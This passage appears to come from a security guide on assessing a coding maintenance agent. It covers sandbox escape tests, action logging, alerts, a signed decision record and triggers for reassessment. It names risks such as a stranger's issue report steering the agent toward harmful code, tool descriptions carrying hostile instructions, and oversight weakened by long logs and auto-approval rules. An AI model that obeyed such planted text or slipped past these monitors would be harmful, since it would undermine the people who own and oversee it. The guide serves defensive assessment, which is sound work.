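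To test the virtual machine, the assessor runs a harmless script inside it that tries to do four forbidden things:

- open a decoy file in the developer's home folder
- contact an address that isn't on the list
- look up a name that isn't on the list
- write outside the project copy

GitLab recommends a similar run that prints its own evidence. The assessor then disables the sandbox's settings and checks that the agent refuses to start. Anthropic warns that its runtime can start normally without loading the user's settings.

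The agent also has to remain useful, so the developer gives it ten old issue reports and compares its fixes with the ones it wrote before the changes.

Finally, a colleague secretly adds a harmless marker line to three of the next fixes, and the developer notices all three. This only weakly supports a likelihood of 1, because a reviewer who missed a third of such lines would still catch all three about 30% of the time. The colleague should repeat the exercise every few months.

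### What to log

The log should let somebody reconstruct how a stranger's text led to an action. For the maintenance agent, it needs:

- the issue report that started each run
- every tool call, with the arguments that the model wrote and the ones that the server received
- every outgoing connection and name lookup, and which credential went with it
- every approval or refusal, with the exact text that the person saw
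- the versions, settings and tool descriptions at each start

*Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) describes one way to collect the outgoing requests, by placing a recorder between the MCP servers and the services they contact. The recorder captures the addresses, login steps and values sent.

The log should be stored outside the virtual machine, where the agent can't change it, and should identify credentials by name without including their values. It will contain text written by strangers, so another agent asked to summarise it will also be reading untrusted text.

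Such a log is too long for anyone to read in full. Docker's *17,600 Actions* (2026) calculates that spending thirty seconds on each recorded action in July's attack on Hugging Face would take 147 hours. The developer therefore sets automatic alerts for a few events that should never happen, such as a connection to an unlisted address.

### Recording the decision

| Entry | Assessor's record, December 4, 2026 |
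|---|---|
| Decision | The maintenance agent may run, on the conditions below. |
| Scope | The host application, the model, the code search, file-writing and message-sending servers, and the virtual machine, at the versions in today's inventory. |
| Conditions | No Git tool. No developer credentials in the virtual machine. No automatic updates. The developer reviews and test-runs every fix before using it. |
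| Remaining risk | A stranger's report could lead to harmful code that the developer fails to notice (9). The agent could post misleading messages to the team (6). A tampered library could misuse the model key or the chat token (1). |
| Least certain | Whether the developer will keep reviewing carefully after the fiftieth fix. |
| Not assessed | The chat service, the issue tracker and the model provider's own systems. |
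| Accepted by | The developer, as the agent's owner. |
| Stop the agent if | It tries to contact an unlisted address, a tool description changes, or the sandbox fails to start. |
| Next review | January 4, 2027, or earlier if anything in the scope or conditions changes. |

The recorded decision covers one particular setup and does not mean the agent is safe in general. If the developer reconnects the Git server for a busy week, the decision no longer applies.

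### When to assess again

| Change | Why it matters | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New version of a tool, library, model, host application or sandbox | Defaults and behaviour can change. Claude Code made automatic approval the default for many users on August 14, 2026. | The settings check and all the placeholder tests |
| New tool | It can combine with every tool already there. A fourth tool would add six ordered pairs. | The labels, the links and the list of paths |
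| Changed tool description | It can change when the model uses the tool, or contain hostile instructions. | A comparison with the saved description, then a reading of the code |
| Wider permission | It can turn a harmless path into a damaging one. | The damage scores and the sandbox tests |
| New source of text | It may let more people influence the agent. | The reach scores, after finding out who can write to it |

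Wider permissions are the easiest of these to miss, because nobody has to install anything to grant them. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking the user. Each rule may have seemed minor when it was saved. At every review, the assessor should compare the saved rules with those in the last record and delete any that nobody can explain.
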